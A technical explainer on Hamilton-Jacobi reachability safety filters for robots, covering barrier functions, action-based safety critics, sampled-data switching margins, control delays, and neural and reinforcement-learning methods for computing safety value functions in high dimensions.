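Both smooth filters need the gradient of V, which doesn't exist at a crease, such as the one a car meets when it heads straight for an obstacle. Borquez and colleagues used the gradient from one side of the crease. With either side's gradient, the car passed the obstacle, on the left or the right, and reached its goal. They also replaced V with a neural-network approximation that had no creases. Its tube was slightly larger, which left the car a little less space.

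*Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) tests 129 candidate actions at once instead of using gradients. The candidates include the nominal action, the extremes of the allowed range, random variations and a learned recovery action. For each one, the filter predicts the next state and checks whether V has fallen too far. It then applies the closest candidate that passes. This works at a crease, but the filter can only choose from the actions it has sampled.

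### Barrier functions from reachability

The blending condition has the same form as the one that defines a control barrier function. A function B qualifies if every state in its safe set has an available action with

∇B · f ≥ −γB.

(The general definition allows other increasing functions of B on the right.) It is hard to find a B that meets the condition with the robot's actual brakes or motors. Choi and colleagues note that the margin function l usually doesn't. In the wall example, l = x, which changes at the rate −v. Braking can't change v instantly, so if the robot is close to the wall and moving fast, no action satisfies the condition.

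The safety value function V is a valid barrier function wherever it has a gradient, and every valid barrier function for the same failure set has a safe set that fits inside V's. Borquez and colleagues compared a barrier function with blending on the blimp. They built the barrier function from the distance to the obstacles and set its rate to 4. The result was very similar to blending with γ = 4, but the cost was somewhat higher because the barrier function ruled out more states. They had to tune the barrier function to cover the whole tube, and they warn that poor tuning can make such a filter too cautious or too optimistic.

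Choi and colleagues instead put the permitted rate of decrease into the reachability problem itself. Their *control barrier-value function* is

B_γ(x,t) = min over disturbance strategies of max over control signals of [the minimum of e^{γ(s−t)} l(x(s)) over all times s from t to T].

The exponential factor grows with time, so a small margin later counts for more than the same margin now. This lets the robot approach an obstacle as long as it does so slowly enough. The factor is always positive and can't change the sign of the result, so B_γ has exactly the same safe set as V. It solves a slightly altered version of the Hamilton-Jacobi inequality:

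min{ ∂B_γ/∂t + H(x, ∇B_γ) + γB_γ, l(x) − B_γ } = 0.

B_γ equals V when γ = 0. If γ is positive, a quadratic program can filter the nominal action at every state, and Choi and colleagues prove that the program has a solution wherever B_γ is differentiable.

The filter based on B_γ and the blending filter behave differently even with the same γ. Suppose again that the robot coasts towards the wall at 2 m/s and γ = 1. The B_γ filter lets it coast until it is 2 metres away, whereas blending starts to brake at 2.5 metres. If the robot somehow reached 1 metre without slowing down, B_γ would be about 0.77, between V = 0.5 and l = 1. Blending would then apply 75% of full braking, but the B_γ filter would brake fully, because the altered inequality permits only the best available action once B_γ drops below l.

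In a simulation by Choi and colleagues, a point mass with limited acceleration reached its target with γ = 0.5 but not with 0.2 or 0. In another, a car with γ = 10 steered around an obstacle more smoothly than under a least-restrictive filter. They also compared a filter that guarantees safety for a fixed period, such as five seconds, with one that guarantees it permanently. The permanent filter kept the car safe but stopped it from reaching its goal, while the fixed-period filter let it arrive in time. A fixed-period guarantee suits a task that ends at a known time, but it gives no protection afterwards.

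B_γ must be recomputed whenever γ changes. Borquez and colleagues avoid this by adding γ to the filter after computing V. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, keep B_γ but give their neural network γ as an extra state variable that the dynamics leave unchanged, so they can adjust it after training. Their filter ran on a real car in about 3 milliseconds per step.

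### Testing the state or testing the action

V(x) describes where the robot is, but it can't tell a good action from a bad one without a model of what each action would do. The safety critic Q(x,u) includes the action. It is the smallest margin the robot will have if it takes action u now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. Leaving out the disturbance,

Q(x,u) = min{ l(x), V(f(x,u)) },

where f(x,u) is the next state. The best action at x gives back the state's value, so V(x) is the maximum of Q(x,u) over u.

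The two tests can give different results. When the robot in the corridor is 2.1 metres from the pillar and needs 2 metres to stop, V = 0.1. A filter that tests the state lets the robot take one more step, after which it can no longer stop before the pillar. Before that step, Q for the command "keep walking" is already −0.1, so a filter that tests the action brakes in time. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) uses a test of the proposed action to define a perfect filter.

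The invariance argument also carries over. According to *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025), a function Q is a valid filter if, whenever it allows an action, the current state is outside the failure set and the next state has at least one action that Q also allows. The robot then never runs out of allowed actions.

A smooth filter can also use Q. In discrete time, the barrier condition limits how much V may shrink in one step: V(next state) ≥ (1 − α)V(x), with α between 0 and 1. The filter can ensure this without predicting the next state by requiring Q(x,u) ≥ (1 − α)V(x). *State-action control barrier functions* (2023) proposed the general idea of building the action into a barrier function, partly to reduce computation while the robot is running. *Safety with Agency* uses a Q-based constraint for a racing simulator where the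 filter has no access to the equations of motion.

This makes Q attractive for robots that are hard to model, but a grid for Q needs an axis for every action variable as well as every state variable. Engineers therefore usually train a neural network instead. *FAITH* (2026), which trains such a network without a model of the robot, describes its output as a practical estimate of safety, not a formal certificate.

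A learned model of the robot can also be wrong. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the two options in simulations where the filter used camera images. One version applied Q directly to the proposed action. The other used a learned model to predict the next state, then checked whether any action from there was safe. They concluded that prediction is likely to work better when the vision network is well suited to learning such a model, and that applying Q directly is preferable when it isn't.

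## Why can a filter that is safe in continuous time fail on a real control clock?

The safety proof for the least-restrictive filter requires the fallback to take over the instant V reaches zero. But a real controller reads its sensors, picks an action and holds it until the next update, Δt later. Engineers call this a *zero-order hold*.

For example, with ten updates a second, the robot coasting towards the wall at 2 m/s can go from V = 0.1 m to V = −0.1 m between one update and the next. Even if the filter then brakes fully, the robot hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s. The impact speed depends on when the updates fall. In the worst case, one comes just before V reaches zero, and the robot hits the wall at nearly 1.3 m/s.

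Holding the fallback action can also cause a failure, even if the filter switches in time. This does no harm at the wall, because full braking stays the right action until the robot stops. But a car driving between a pillar and a wall might need to steer hard left for a twentieth of a second and then hard right. With ten updates a second, it has to hold the left turn for twice as long.

### Margins set by hand

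The usual remedy is to switch early, at V = ε. The Turtlebot's margin of 0.05 m, for example, is the distance it drives in a sixth of a second. Borquez and colleagues also needed a margin of 0.1 to bring their simulated rocket into the landing zone, even though its controller updated every 0.0005 seconds. They gave no rule for choosing either margin and left a thorough analysis to future work.

A single margin can't suit every state, because V falls faster in some states than in others. At ten updates a second, V falls by 0.2 m per interval for a robot coasting towards the wall at 2 m/s, by 0.05 m at 0.5 m/s and by 0.4 m at 4 m/s. A margin of 0.2 m is therefore right at 2 m/s, four times what is needed at 0.5 m/s and half of what is needed at 4 m/s. A margin that is too large keeps the robot out of space it could safely use.

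Some switching margins account for things other than the clock. In *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024) used a switching margin of 0.49 m on a four-legged robot, which they calculated to cover the errors of a neural network.

### Safe sets for held actions

A more principled approach builds the clock into the safe set. Mitchell, Chen and Oishi (2012), in *Ensuring Safety of Nonlinear Sampled Data Systems through Reachability*, did this in four steps:

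1. Choose a short list of actions, such as seven levels of acceleration.
2. For each action, find the states from which holding it for one interval leads to failure at any moment in that interval.
3. Mark a state as lost if every action on the list fails. Treat the lost states as the new failure set and repeat until the set stops growing.
4. Around the result, add a band of states from which some control could reach a lost state before the next update.

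The filter restricts the nominal controller only inside the band, where each action must pass a test of where the robot will be at the next update. Step 2 covers the whole interval between updates because checking only the update times could miss a collision when a fast robot crosses a thin obstacle.

Mitchell, Chen and Oishi tried the method on an object that the controller pushes forwards or backwards and has to keep within limits on position and speed. The update interval makes little difference in the plain version of this problem, so they made the effect of the push reverse every half unit of distance. A continuous controller can always slow the object by reversing its push in time, but one that updates once per time unit can't always do so, because an object moving at one unit of speed passes two reversals between updates. As the interval grew from 0.1 to 1.0, the set of states from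 which the controller could keep the object within its limits shrank. The method guarantees safety in exact mathematics, but they warn that its numerical implementation doesn't preserve the guarantee.

The 2012 method also marks some states as lost when the robot could still be saved. *An Improved Algorithm for Robust Safety Analysis of Sampled Data Systems* (Mitchell and Kaynama, 2015) showed that this happens because the method's sets stay safe even if the time between updates varies by up to a full interval, which is more protection than a regular clock needs. The improved algorithm finds the exact safe set for a regular clock and lets the designer specify how irregular the updates may be.

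Dabadie, Kaynama and Tomlin, in *A Practical Reachability-Based Collision Avoidance Algorithm for Sampled-Data Systems*, ran a method of this type on a real wheeled robot while a person drove a second robot at it. The lost set stopped growing after three intervals. Although the method accounts for the control clock, they still needed a threshold of 0.5 m, set by experiment, to cover measurement noise, delay and numerical error.

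Barrier functions need similar corrections. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) redefines the safe set around a backup controller that holds each action between updates. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025) adds a second-order estimate of how the barrier function will change before the next update.

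### One hostile interval

Most reachability software still assumes continuous control, so Borquez keeps the ordinary V and changes only where the filter switches. The new boundary encloses the *one-step expanded tube*, which contains every state from which the robot could enter the ordinary tube within one interval. This is essentially the fourth step of the 2012 method, applied to a tube computed for continuous control.

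The nominal controller might do anything during the interval, so the calculation treats it as a second adversary alongside the disturbance:

V_Δt(x) = min over control signals of min over disturbance strategies of [the minimum of V(x(s)) over the next Δt seconds].

If V_Δt is positive, even a controller that is trying to crash can't reach the tube before the next update. The function solves a familiar inequality,

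min{ ∂V_Δt/∂t + H_Δt, V(x) − V_Δt(x,t) } = 0, with V_Δt(x,Δt) = V(x),

where

H_Δt = min over u of min over d of ∇V_Δt · f(x, u, d).

Compared with the original inequality, V replaces the margin function l, the control minimises instead of maximising, and the game lasts only one interval. An existing solver can handle all three changes. The filter then applies the nominal action where V_Δt > 0 and the fallback elsewhere.

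The wall again gives an exact formula. Suppose the robot can accelerate towards the wall as hard as it can brake, and there is no disturbance. In one hostile interval it covers vΔt + aΔt²/2 and reaches a speed of v + aΔt. It then needs

(v + aΔt)²/(2a) = v²/(2a) + vΔt + aΔt²/2

to stop. Adding the two distances gives the switching distance:

v²/(2a) + 2vΔt + aΔt².

At 2 m/s, with a = 4 m/s² and Δt = 0.1 s, this distance is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.04 = 0.94 m, compared with 0.50 m in continuous time. The table compares it with the distance that would be enough if the nominal controller always coasted.

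| Δt | Enough for a coasting robot | One-step expanded tube |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 0.52 m | 0.54 m |
| 0.05 s | 0.60 m | 0.71 m |
| 0.1 s | 0.70 m | 0.94 m |
| 0.2 s | 0.90 m | 1.46 m |
| 0.4 s | 1.30 m | 2.74 m |

The gap between the columns is the extra distance needed to allow for any nominal controller, and it grows quickly as the clock slows. Unlike a fixed ε, this distance depends on the state. At 0.5 m/s and ten updates a second, the filter switches at 0.17 m.

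Borquez's safety proof starts from an update at which V_Δt is positive and considers where the robot could be one interval later. If V_Δt is still positive, the nominal controller can continue. If V_Δt is zero or negative but V is positive, the fallback takes over while the robot is still outside the ordinary tube. V cannot already be zero or negative, because that would contradict the definition of V_Δt.

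The proof's weak point is its second case, which uses the continuous-time result to conclude that the fallback can keep the robot out of the tube from then on. That result assumes the fallback can change its action at every instant, but on a real clock the robot has to hold each fallback action for Δt too. The argument still works at the wall because the action never needs to change, but it may not work for a car that has to steer.

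### A simulated car

Borquez tested the expanded tube on the simulated wheeled robot described earlier, which drives at 0.3 m/s. The nominal controller ignored the obstacles. The filter had the exact state and an exact model of the robot, to help separate the effect of late switching from other errors. Borquez ran each filter 100 times at each of four update intervals, from random starting positions. The penetration figures below are medians over the failed runs.

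| Δt | Safe runs, ordinary tube | Safe runs, expanded tube | Deepest penetration, ordinary tube | Deepest penetration, expanded tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 11 | 67 | 15.7 mm | 7.5 mm |
| 0.2 s | 5 | 82 | 27.8 mm | 5.7 mm |
| 0.3 s | 6 | 85 | 35.7 mm | 16.3 mm |
| 0.4 s | 6 | 86 | 46.1 mm | 12.1 mm |

With the ordinary tube, at least 89 of every 100 runs ended in a collision, even with updates every 0.1 s. The expanded tube prevented most of these collisions and made the rest shallower. But despite the proof, 33 runs failed at 0.1 s and 14 at 0.4 s. Borquez accepts that the method therefore gives no guarantee, and attributes the failures to V, which assumes continuous control. This assumption is the gap in the second case of the proof. At 0.4 s, the robot holds each turn for 12 cm of travel, and its heading can change by 17 degrees over that distance.

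Oddly, the filter did better with slower updates. Borquez's likely explanation is that the expanded tube assumes an adversarial nominal controller, while the real one only ignored the obstacles, leaving unused margin that grows with Δt and makes up for other errors. The 2 cm grid may also have contributed. The robot moves only about 3 cm in 0.1 s, so the expansion at that setting was not much wider than a grid cell, and the typical penetration was smaller than one. The study didn't test a finer grid, so it can't separate the two causes.

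The comparison also leaves out a filter with a well-tuned ε, which is the remedy engineers use. Borquez compared the expanded tube with a filter that had no margin, so the results show that switching early matters a great deal, but not that the new boundary is better than a hand-tuned one.

One way to close the remaining gap is to compute V for a robot that acts in steps, which Borquez suggests as future work. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* already does this with a learned value function, solving the recursion in steps of 0.05 seconds.

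### Old measurements and late commands

Even a filter designed for its clock may act on old information, because sensors take time to produce a measurement and the computer takes time to choose an action. If the total delay is τ, the fallback takes effect up to Δt + τ after the last measurement that looked safe, so Δt + τ replaces Δt in the wall formula. A delay of 50 milliseconds raises the switching distance from 0.94 m to 1.19 m.

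In *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026) analysed computing delay for barrier-function filters on linear systems. While the computer works out a new action, the robot keeps applying the old one, which must remain safe. The new action must also be safe in the state the robot will be in when the action takes effect, not just in the state the sensors measured. Their filter therefore satisfies the barrier condition with a margin, which must grow in proportion to the computing time. The robot's limited control authority caps this margin, so beyond a certain delay their method can no longer guarantee safety.

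A filter can miss its deadline even when its average computing time is well within the control period. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), a filter checked an operator's commands to a humanoid every 20 milliseconds. Solving the optimisation problem took about 0.5 milliseconds on average. Filtering and sending a command took less than 6 milliseconds on average but up to 22.2, longer than the control period. Recomputing V while the robot moves would add to the delay. Weekly and Bayen solved their three-variable problem 66 times a second on an embedded computer, or about once every 15 milliseconds, using a coarser grid than on the workstation.

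A robot can compensate for a known delay by predicting where it will be when its next command takes effect and checking safety there. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) does this and adds a margin for prediction errors. *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm* (2026) measured how much prediction helps a swarm with a barrier-function filter. Without delay, no agents collided. With 50 agents and a 250-millisecond update period, half collided when the filter used old positions, and none did when it used a learned predictor. At 125 milliseconds, using old positions caused no collisions, but the predictor's errors caused 0.4% of the agents to collide.

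On a physical robot, these effects are hard to tell apart. Derajić ran ten trials in which one or two pedestrians deliberately crossed a wheeled robot's path, and the robot avoided them every time. In a representative run, the value the filter was supposed to keep positive fell slightly below zero as the pedestrians passed. Derajić names three possible causes: a mismatch between the model and the robot, noisy and delayed estimates of the pedestrians' positions, and actions held constant between updates. Training had treated the robot and the pedestrians as 5 cm larger in radius than they were, so a slightly negative value did not mean a collision.

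## How is the value function found when the robot has too many dimensions for a grid?

A grid stops being practical at about five or six state variables, and a legged robot has dozens. Engineers can describe the robot with fewer variables or replace the grid with a neural network. A network can learn the value function V from the Hamilton-Jacobi inequality if the equations of motion are available, and by trial and error if they aren't.

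### Fewer variables, more disturbance

A *reduced-order model* keeps only the variables that matter most for the failure in question. For a legged robot walking among obstacles, these might be position, heading and speed. A separate controller turns commands such as "slow down" into joint movements, and the filter ignores the joints. With z for the short list of variables, the model is

dz/dt = f(z, u) + d,

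where d covers the difference between what the simple model predicts and what the full robot does. If that difference always stays within the disturbance bound, the fallback computed for the simple model also protects the full robot. In the wall example, if the simple model brakes at 4 m/s² but the legs sometimes manage only 3, a bound of 1 m/s² covers the shortfall at the cost of a larger doomed zone.

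Delays are harder to cover this way. Suppose the legs do deliver 4 m/s² but take 0.1 seconds to respond. At 2 m/s the robot travels 0.2 m during the delay, so it needs 0.7 m to stop instead of 0.5 m. But the braking falls short by the full 4 m/s² during the delay, so the bound has to be 4 m/s². An adversary allowed to push this hard all the time can cancel the brakes completely, so the model treats a collision as unavoidable whenever the robot is moving toward the wall.

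Putting the delay back into the state fixes this. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* does this for a car by making the steering angle and drive force state variables, which the controller can change only at limited rates. The disturbance represents turning forces that the model omits and errors in sideways velocity. At half strength, it can push a car travelling at 20 m/s sideways at up to 3.15 m/s. An allowance of this kind doesn't cover every error. In simulations with a true friction coefficient of 0.92, a filter that assumed 0.72 let the car leave the track in 40% of runs, and one that assumed 1.12 did so in 43%.

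This car model has eight variables, so a grid with 100 points per axis would need 10¹⁶ cells. Removing more variables would shrink the grid, but a safety filter built on a reduced model can't prevent failures that the model's state doesn't describe. If the model leaves out the robot's tilt, the filter can keep the robot away from walls but can't detect when the robot is about to fall.

Some problems can be reduced to fewer dimensions without losing accuracy. In *DeepReach*, Bansal and Tomlin (2020) studied a car trying to ram another car. Describing both cars takes six variables, but three are enough because only their relative position and heading matter. With two evading cars and one pursuer, there are nine variables. The usual shortcut is to compute a tube for each pair of cars and combine the tubes, but this misses states in which the pursuer can force the two evaders to collide with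 each other, although each could escape if it were alone with the pursuer. Bansal and Tomlin found these states by solving the nine-variable problem with a neural network.

### Training on the equation

DeepReach replaces the table of values with a network V_θ(x,t), where θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. Nobody knows the correct values in advance, so training instead measures how badly the network violates the Hamilton-Jacobi inequality at randomly chosen states and times. The loss, which training tries to reduce, has two parts:

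- at the final time T, the error |V_θ(x,T) − l(x)|;
- at every sampled time, λ · |min{∂V_θ/∂t + H(x, ∇V_θ), l(x) − V_θ(x,t)}|.

The number λ sets the balance between the two errors. Without the error at the final time, a network could output −100 everywhere, marking every state as lost, and still satisfy the inequality perfectly, because all its slopes would be zero and l − V would be positive.

Training first fits the network to l at time T, then gradually adds earlier times, working backward much as a grid solver does. The slopes come from differentiating the network, so their quality matters. Common networks built from straight-line pieces have slopes that jump between pieces. Bansal and Tomlin used sine functions instead, and the alternatives they tried had mean squared errors about ten times as large.

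On the three-variable pursuit problem, DeepReach had a mean squared error of 0.00019 against the exact solution and put 0.43% of the state space on the wrong side of the tube's edge. The error was 0.00021 on a six-variable version of the same problem. Training took 16 hours for three variables, 17 for six, 20 for nine and 25 for ten. The time grows slowly because it depends on how complicated V is rather than on the number of grid cells. Bansal and Tomlin don't expect DeepReach to overcome the curse of dimensionality in general, since some robots may have a value function with no simple shape to learn.

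Later versions build known facts into the network. Dallas and colleagues write it as

V_θ(x,t) = l(x) + (T − t) · Π_θ(x,t),

where Π_θ is the part that the network learns. At t = T the second term vanishes, so the final values are exactly right. Derajić has the network learn a correction that can't be negative and subtracts it from l. The result never exceeds l, so even a badly trained network can't label a state inside a known obstacle as safe. It can still misjudge states outside the obstacle from which a collision is unavoidable.

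### Labels from simulated plans

Small violations of the inequality at each moment can add up to a large error in V over several seconds. In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) therefore also give the network approximate values of V to learn from. They compute these values with model predictive control, a method that repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out only the start of the best plan. The planner simulates possible action sequences from a sampled state, and the smallest margin along the best sequence becomes the label for that state. The loss includes both the violation of the inequality and the difference between V_θ and the label.

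For an avoidance problem without disturbances, V is the best result any plan can achieve, so a label from one simulated plan can be too low but not too high. If the planner searches poorly, the labels make the network too cautious. With disturbances, a label can also be too high, because an adversary choosing the disturbance could respond to the plan. The 2025 method doesn't handle disturbances.

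Derajić generates labels with a tree search that tries only the corners of the allowed range of actions, which is enough if the action enters the equations of motion linearly. Two inputs give four corners, so six successive decisions give 4,096 plans, which a graphics processor can simulate in parallel. Together with the inequality loss, these labels replaced the grid solver for systems with up to 13 state variables.

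### Samples along the edge

Random samples seldom land near the edge of the tube, where an error matters most. Dallas and colleagues find the edge using Pontryagin's maximum principle, a set of conditions from the 1950s that an optimal path must satisfy. They look for paths that only just stay out of the failure set:

1. Find states where the robot touches the failure set but the best action stops it from going any further in. There, l(x) = 0 and ∇l · f = 0.
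2. At each of these states, set a vector p equal to ∇l.
3. Run the robot's motion backward in time, always choosing the action that maximises p · f, while p changes according to dp/dt = −(∂f/∂x)ᵀp.

In the wall example, the backward path finds the edge of the tube without a grid or a trained network. The only state that qualifies in step 1 is the robot standing still against the wall, where p starts as (1, 0). Half a second earlier, under full braking at 4 m/s², the robot was 0.5 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, which is exactly on the edge of the tube. At that state, p is (1, −0.5), which gives the slopes of V.

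For a racing car with eight state variables, Dallas and colleagues took 60% of the training samples from near such paths and compared the result with uniform sampling near the track's boundary. After 30,000 rounds of training, a small network had a failure rate of 30%, compared with 66% under uniform sampling, and a larger network had a rate of 45%, compared with 50%. They also measured each safe set's overlap with a reference, where 1 is a perfect match. The small network scored 0.70, compared with 0.40 under uniform sampling, but after 70,000 rounds the larger one scored 0.75, compared with 0.72. Sampling along the edge therefore mainly saves training time and data. The reference was a larger DeepReach network trained for longer, so the overlap doesn't measure accuracy against the true safe set.

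### Comparing next states instead of slopes

In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) argue that the main weakness of these methods is their reliance on the slopes of V. Those slopes change abruptly in places, and a smooth network tends to oscillate around them. Their solver goes back to the step-by-step recursion and never differentiates V with respect to the state.

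To choose an action, the solver tries the upper and lower limit of each control input and keeps the one that gives the higher V at the next state. For example, when the robot is 0.8 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, coasting for one 0.1-second step leads to a state with V = 0.10, and full braking leads to one with V = 0.30, so the solver chooses braking. It chooses the disturbance in the same way, but keeps the limit that gives the lower V. For n control inputs and m disturbance inputs, this takes 2(n + m) evaluations of the network.

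A second network, the policy, learns to imitate these choices. The value network then learns from two kinds of target in equal numbers:

- min{l(x), V(next state)}, using the actions found by comparison;
- the smallest margin along several simulated steps under the policy, or V at the last of these states if that is lower.

The solver trains on the last stretch of time first, freezes the result, and uses it as the starting point for the preceding stretch. Before each freeze, it checks its values against simulated runs and gives extra weight to states that it marked safe but that end in failure.

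Feng, Sahin and colleagues compared the solver with the 2025 planner-guided method and with ISAACS, a reinforcement-learning method, on a problem with an exact solution. One variable moves by itself and influences all the others, each of which has its own control. The task is to reach a target set. "False successes" are failing states that a method marks as successful.

| Method | Error, 40 variables | False successes, 40 variables | Error, 80 variables | False successes, 80 variables |
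|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner-guided | 0.007 | 2.6% | 0.026 | 2.1% |
| Gradient-free | 0.006 | 2.3% | 0.023 | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.717 | 23.3% | 5.886 | 25.6% |

The two equation-based methods do about equally well, measured by mean squared error. But the problem has an exact solution because it splits into small, nearly independent pieces, and an 80-variable robot wouldn't split this way.

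The methods differed more on a simulated quadrotor with 13 variables that had to fly through a gate in a wall. No controller could have succeeded from most of the random starting states. The gradient-free policy succeeded from 4.8% of all the starting states and the planner-guided one from 0.6%. The reinforcement-learning policy failed every test flight, although it had marked 68% of the states as safe. The planner that supplies labels in the 2025 method succeeded from only 0.3% by itself, so its labels were probably of little use here. Feng and Bansal worked on both of the equation-based methods, so in that comparison they were improving on their own earlier work. They have less of a stake in the planner-guided results than in the reinforcement-learning ones, which depend on how well they tuned someone else's method.

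The gradient-free solver searches only extreme actions, so it doesn't converge to the exact answer for a robot that acts in steps, and it may be poorly suited to delicate tasks such as handling objects. It also assumes that actions enter the model linearly. DeepReach is easiest to use under the same assumption, because H then has a formula. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) extends DeepReach to systems where H has no formula and each evaluation of H requires solving a small optimisation problem.

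### Why trial and error needs a discount

Reinforcement learning needs only samples, each consisting of a state, an action, the margin l and the next state, so it can work without equations of motion. In principle, a learner could apply the grid solver's undiscounted recursion, V(x) = min{l(x), max over u of V(next state)}, to these samples, but this equation has many wrong solutions. If a robot is standing still 0.6 m from a wall, its next state is the same as its current one, and the equation becomes V = min{0.6, V}. This is true for the correct value, 0.6, but also for 0, −5 and every other number below 0.6. A grid solver avoids the wrong solutions by starting from l and working backward. A neural network starts from random values, and if its value for this state starts at −5, the update will leave it there.

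The missing property is *contraction*. An update contracts if applying it to any two guesses brings them closer together by at least a fixed proportion. Repeated updates then lead to the same answer from any starting guess. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) explains that the standard learning methods need this property to guarantee convergence.

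Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, obtained a contraction by shrinking future margins. In the version that Ganai and colleagues describe, converted to the signs used here, l is zero outside the failure set and negative inside it, and

V(x) = min{l(x), γ · max over u of V(next state)},

with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A doomed state keeps its negative value, though the value fades with the time left before the crash. Every safe state has a value of exactly zero, so V no longer shows how much room the robot has.

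Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, keep the positive margins by mixing in the present one:

V(x) = (1 − γ) · l(x) + γ · min{l(x), max over u of V(next state)}.

One can read γ as the probability that the run continues. With probability 1 − γ, the run ends now and its worst margin is the current one. With discounting, the only solution for the robot standing 0.6 m from the wall is 0.6. If γ = 0.9, a first guess of −5 becomes −4.44 after one update, and each further update removes a tenth of the remaining error.

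### The bias towards safety

The mixing has a dangerous side effect. Suppose the robot is 0.6 m from an obstacle and even its best action leads to a state with V = −0.05. The robot can't avoid a collision, so the correct value is −0.05. With γ = 0.9, the update gives

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × (−0.05) = 0.06 − 0.045 = +0.015,

and the doomed state looks safe. With γ = 0.99 the result is −0.0435, which has the right sign.

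The bias grows with the time left before the crash, because each step mixes its own current margin into the value. If a robot is sliding towards a wall at 1 m/s and cannot stop, and the simulator runs ten steps a second and scores the crash as −0.2, the correct value is −0.2 throughout the slide. The table shows how early the discounted value goes wrong, and how many updates it takes to reduce an initial error to a tenth of its size.

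| γ | Updates needed | Looks safe from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 22 | 0.5 s before the crash |
| 0.99 | about 230 | 1.9 s before the crash |
| 0.999 | about 2,300 | 6.2 s before the crash |

Raising the discount factor γ makes the filter take more account of failures far in the future, but it also slows learning. Training therefore often begins with a low γ, which quickly gives the network roughly correct values, and then raises it towards 1 to remove most of the bias.

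The right γ also depends on how often the controller runs. A discount of 0.99 per step covers roughly the next 10 seconds at ten steps a second, but only about one second at a hundred. The continuous-time theory accounts for this by setting γ = e^(−λΔt), where Δt is the step length in seconds and λ is a fixed discount rate per second. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, as the steps shrink, the learned solution approaches the solution of a discounted Hamilton-Jacobi equation. Smaller steps alone don't remove the bias from discounting, because that equation still contains the discount.

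Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, turn the bias in the cautious direction. Their robot has to reach a target set without failing on the way. For a safety filter, the target could be any state in which the robot can remain safely, such as standing still. Let r(x) be positive inside the target and negative outside. In the signs used here, their update is

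V(x) = (1 − γ) · min{l(x), r(x)} + γ · min{l(x), max{r(x), max over u of V(next state)}}.

If the run ends early, a robot that hasn't reached the target counts as having failed. With r = −0.3 and the other numbers as before, the update gives −0.075, so the doomed state's value stays negative. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues prove that the exact solution never marks a failing state as successful, and that the set of successful states it gives approaches the true set as γ approaches 1. The proof doesn't cover a neural network's errors in approximating that solution.

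### Training the fallback and the critic together

The updates above search for the best action at the next state. This is easy with three possible actions but not with twelve joint motors that can each take any value in a range. *Actor-critic* methods train a second network, the actor, to propose the best action. The critic is the safety critic Q(x,u), and the two learn together in a loop:

1. The actor controls a simulated robot, with some random variation so that it tries new actions. The computer stores each state, action, margin and next state.
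2. For stored samples, training moves Q(x,u) towards (1 − γ) · l(x) + γ · min{l(x), Q(next state, actor's action there)}. The Q on the right is usually an older copy of the critic, so that the target doesn't shift with every update.
3. Training adjusts the actor so that its action at each state has a higher Q.

After training, the actor serves as the fallback policy, and the filter uses the critic's output to determine when to switch to it. The critic estimates how safe the robot will be under this particular actor. This *policy-conditioned value* can't exceed the value under the best possible policy, so a poor actor makes the filter too cautious even if the critic is accurate. Errors in the critic can make the filter either too cautious or not cautious enough.

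To allow for disturbances, ISAACS trains another actor to choose the disturbance that leads to the lowest value. The controller and this adversary adapt to each other while the critic is still learning to evaluate both. Feng, Sahin and colleagues attribute the large errors in their comparison to these simultaneous changes. Each run also provides little information for learning, since its value depends only on the moment when the margin was smallest.

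The way the actor was trained affected its success rate on a problem in which two cars must pass each other beside a stranded vehicle. The policy succeeded in 99.7% of runs when it imitated actions found by comparing next states. When it instead followed the gradient of the value over one simulated step, it succeeded in 92.2% of runs, and with up to five steps, in 80.8%. Longer simulated stretches are not harmful in general, though, and researchers have tested multi-step updates on humanoids.

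Trial and error can handle systems that are hard to describe with the other methods. According to Ganai and colleagues, the 2019 update worked on a simulated running robot with 18 state variables, and later methods without an explicit model handled 112, including lidar readings. A network can also learn a compact state from camera images. *Deep QP Safety Filter* (Kim and Kim, 2026) learns both the safety value and its derivatives, so that a smooth filter can solve its quadratic program without a model of the robot.

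### What each method needs and gives up

| Method | Needs | Gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced-order model on a grid | Simple equations and a bound on everything they leave out | Space that the full robot could use, and protection from failures outside the simple state |
| Network trained on the inequality | Equations of motion and reliable slopes | The grid's predictable accuracy, especially near creases and over long times |
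| Planner-guided training | The same, plus a simulator and a good planner | Protection from disturbances |
| Gradient-free solver | A simulator that can start in any state, with actions that enter linearly | Actions between the extremes |
| Reinforcement learning | Samples from a simulator or robot, including failures | An unbiased value and stable training against an adversary |

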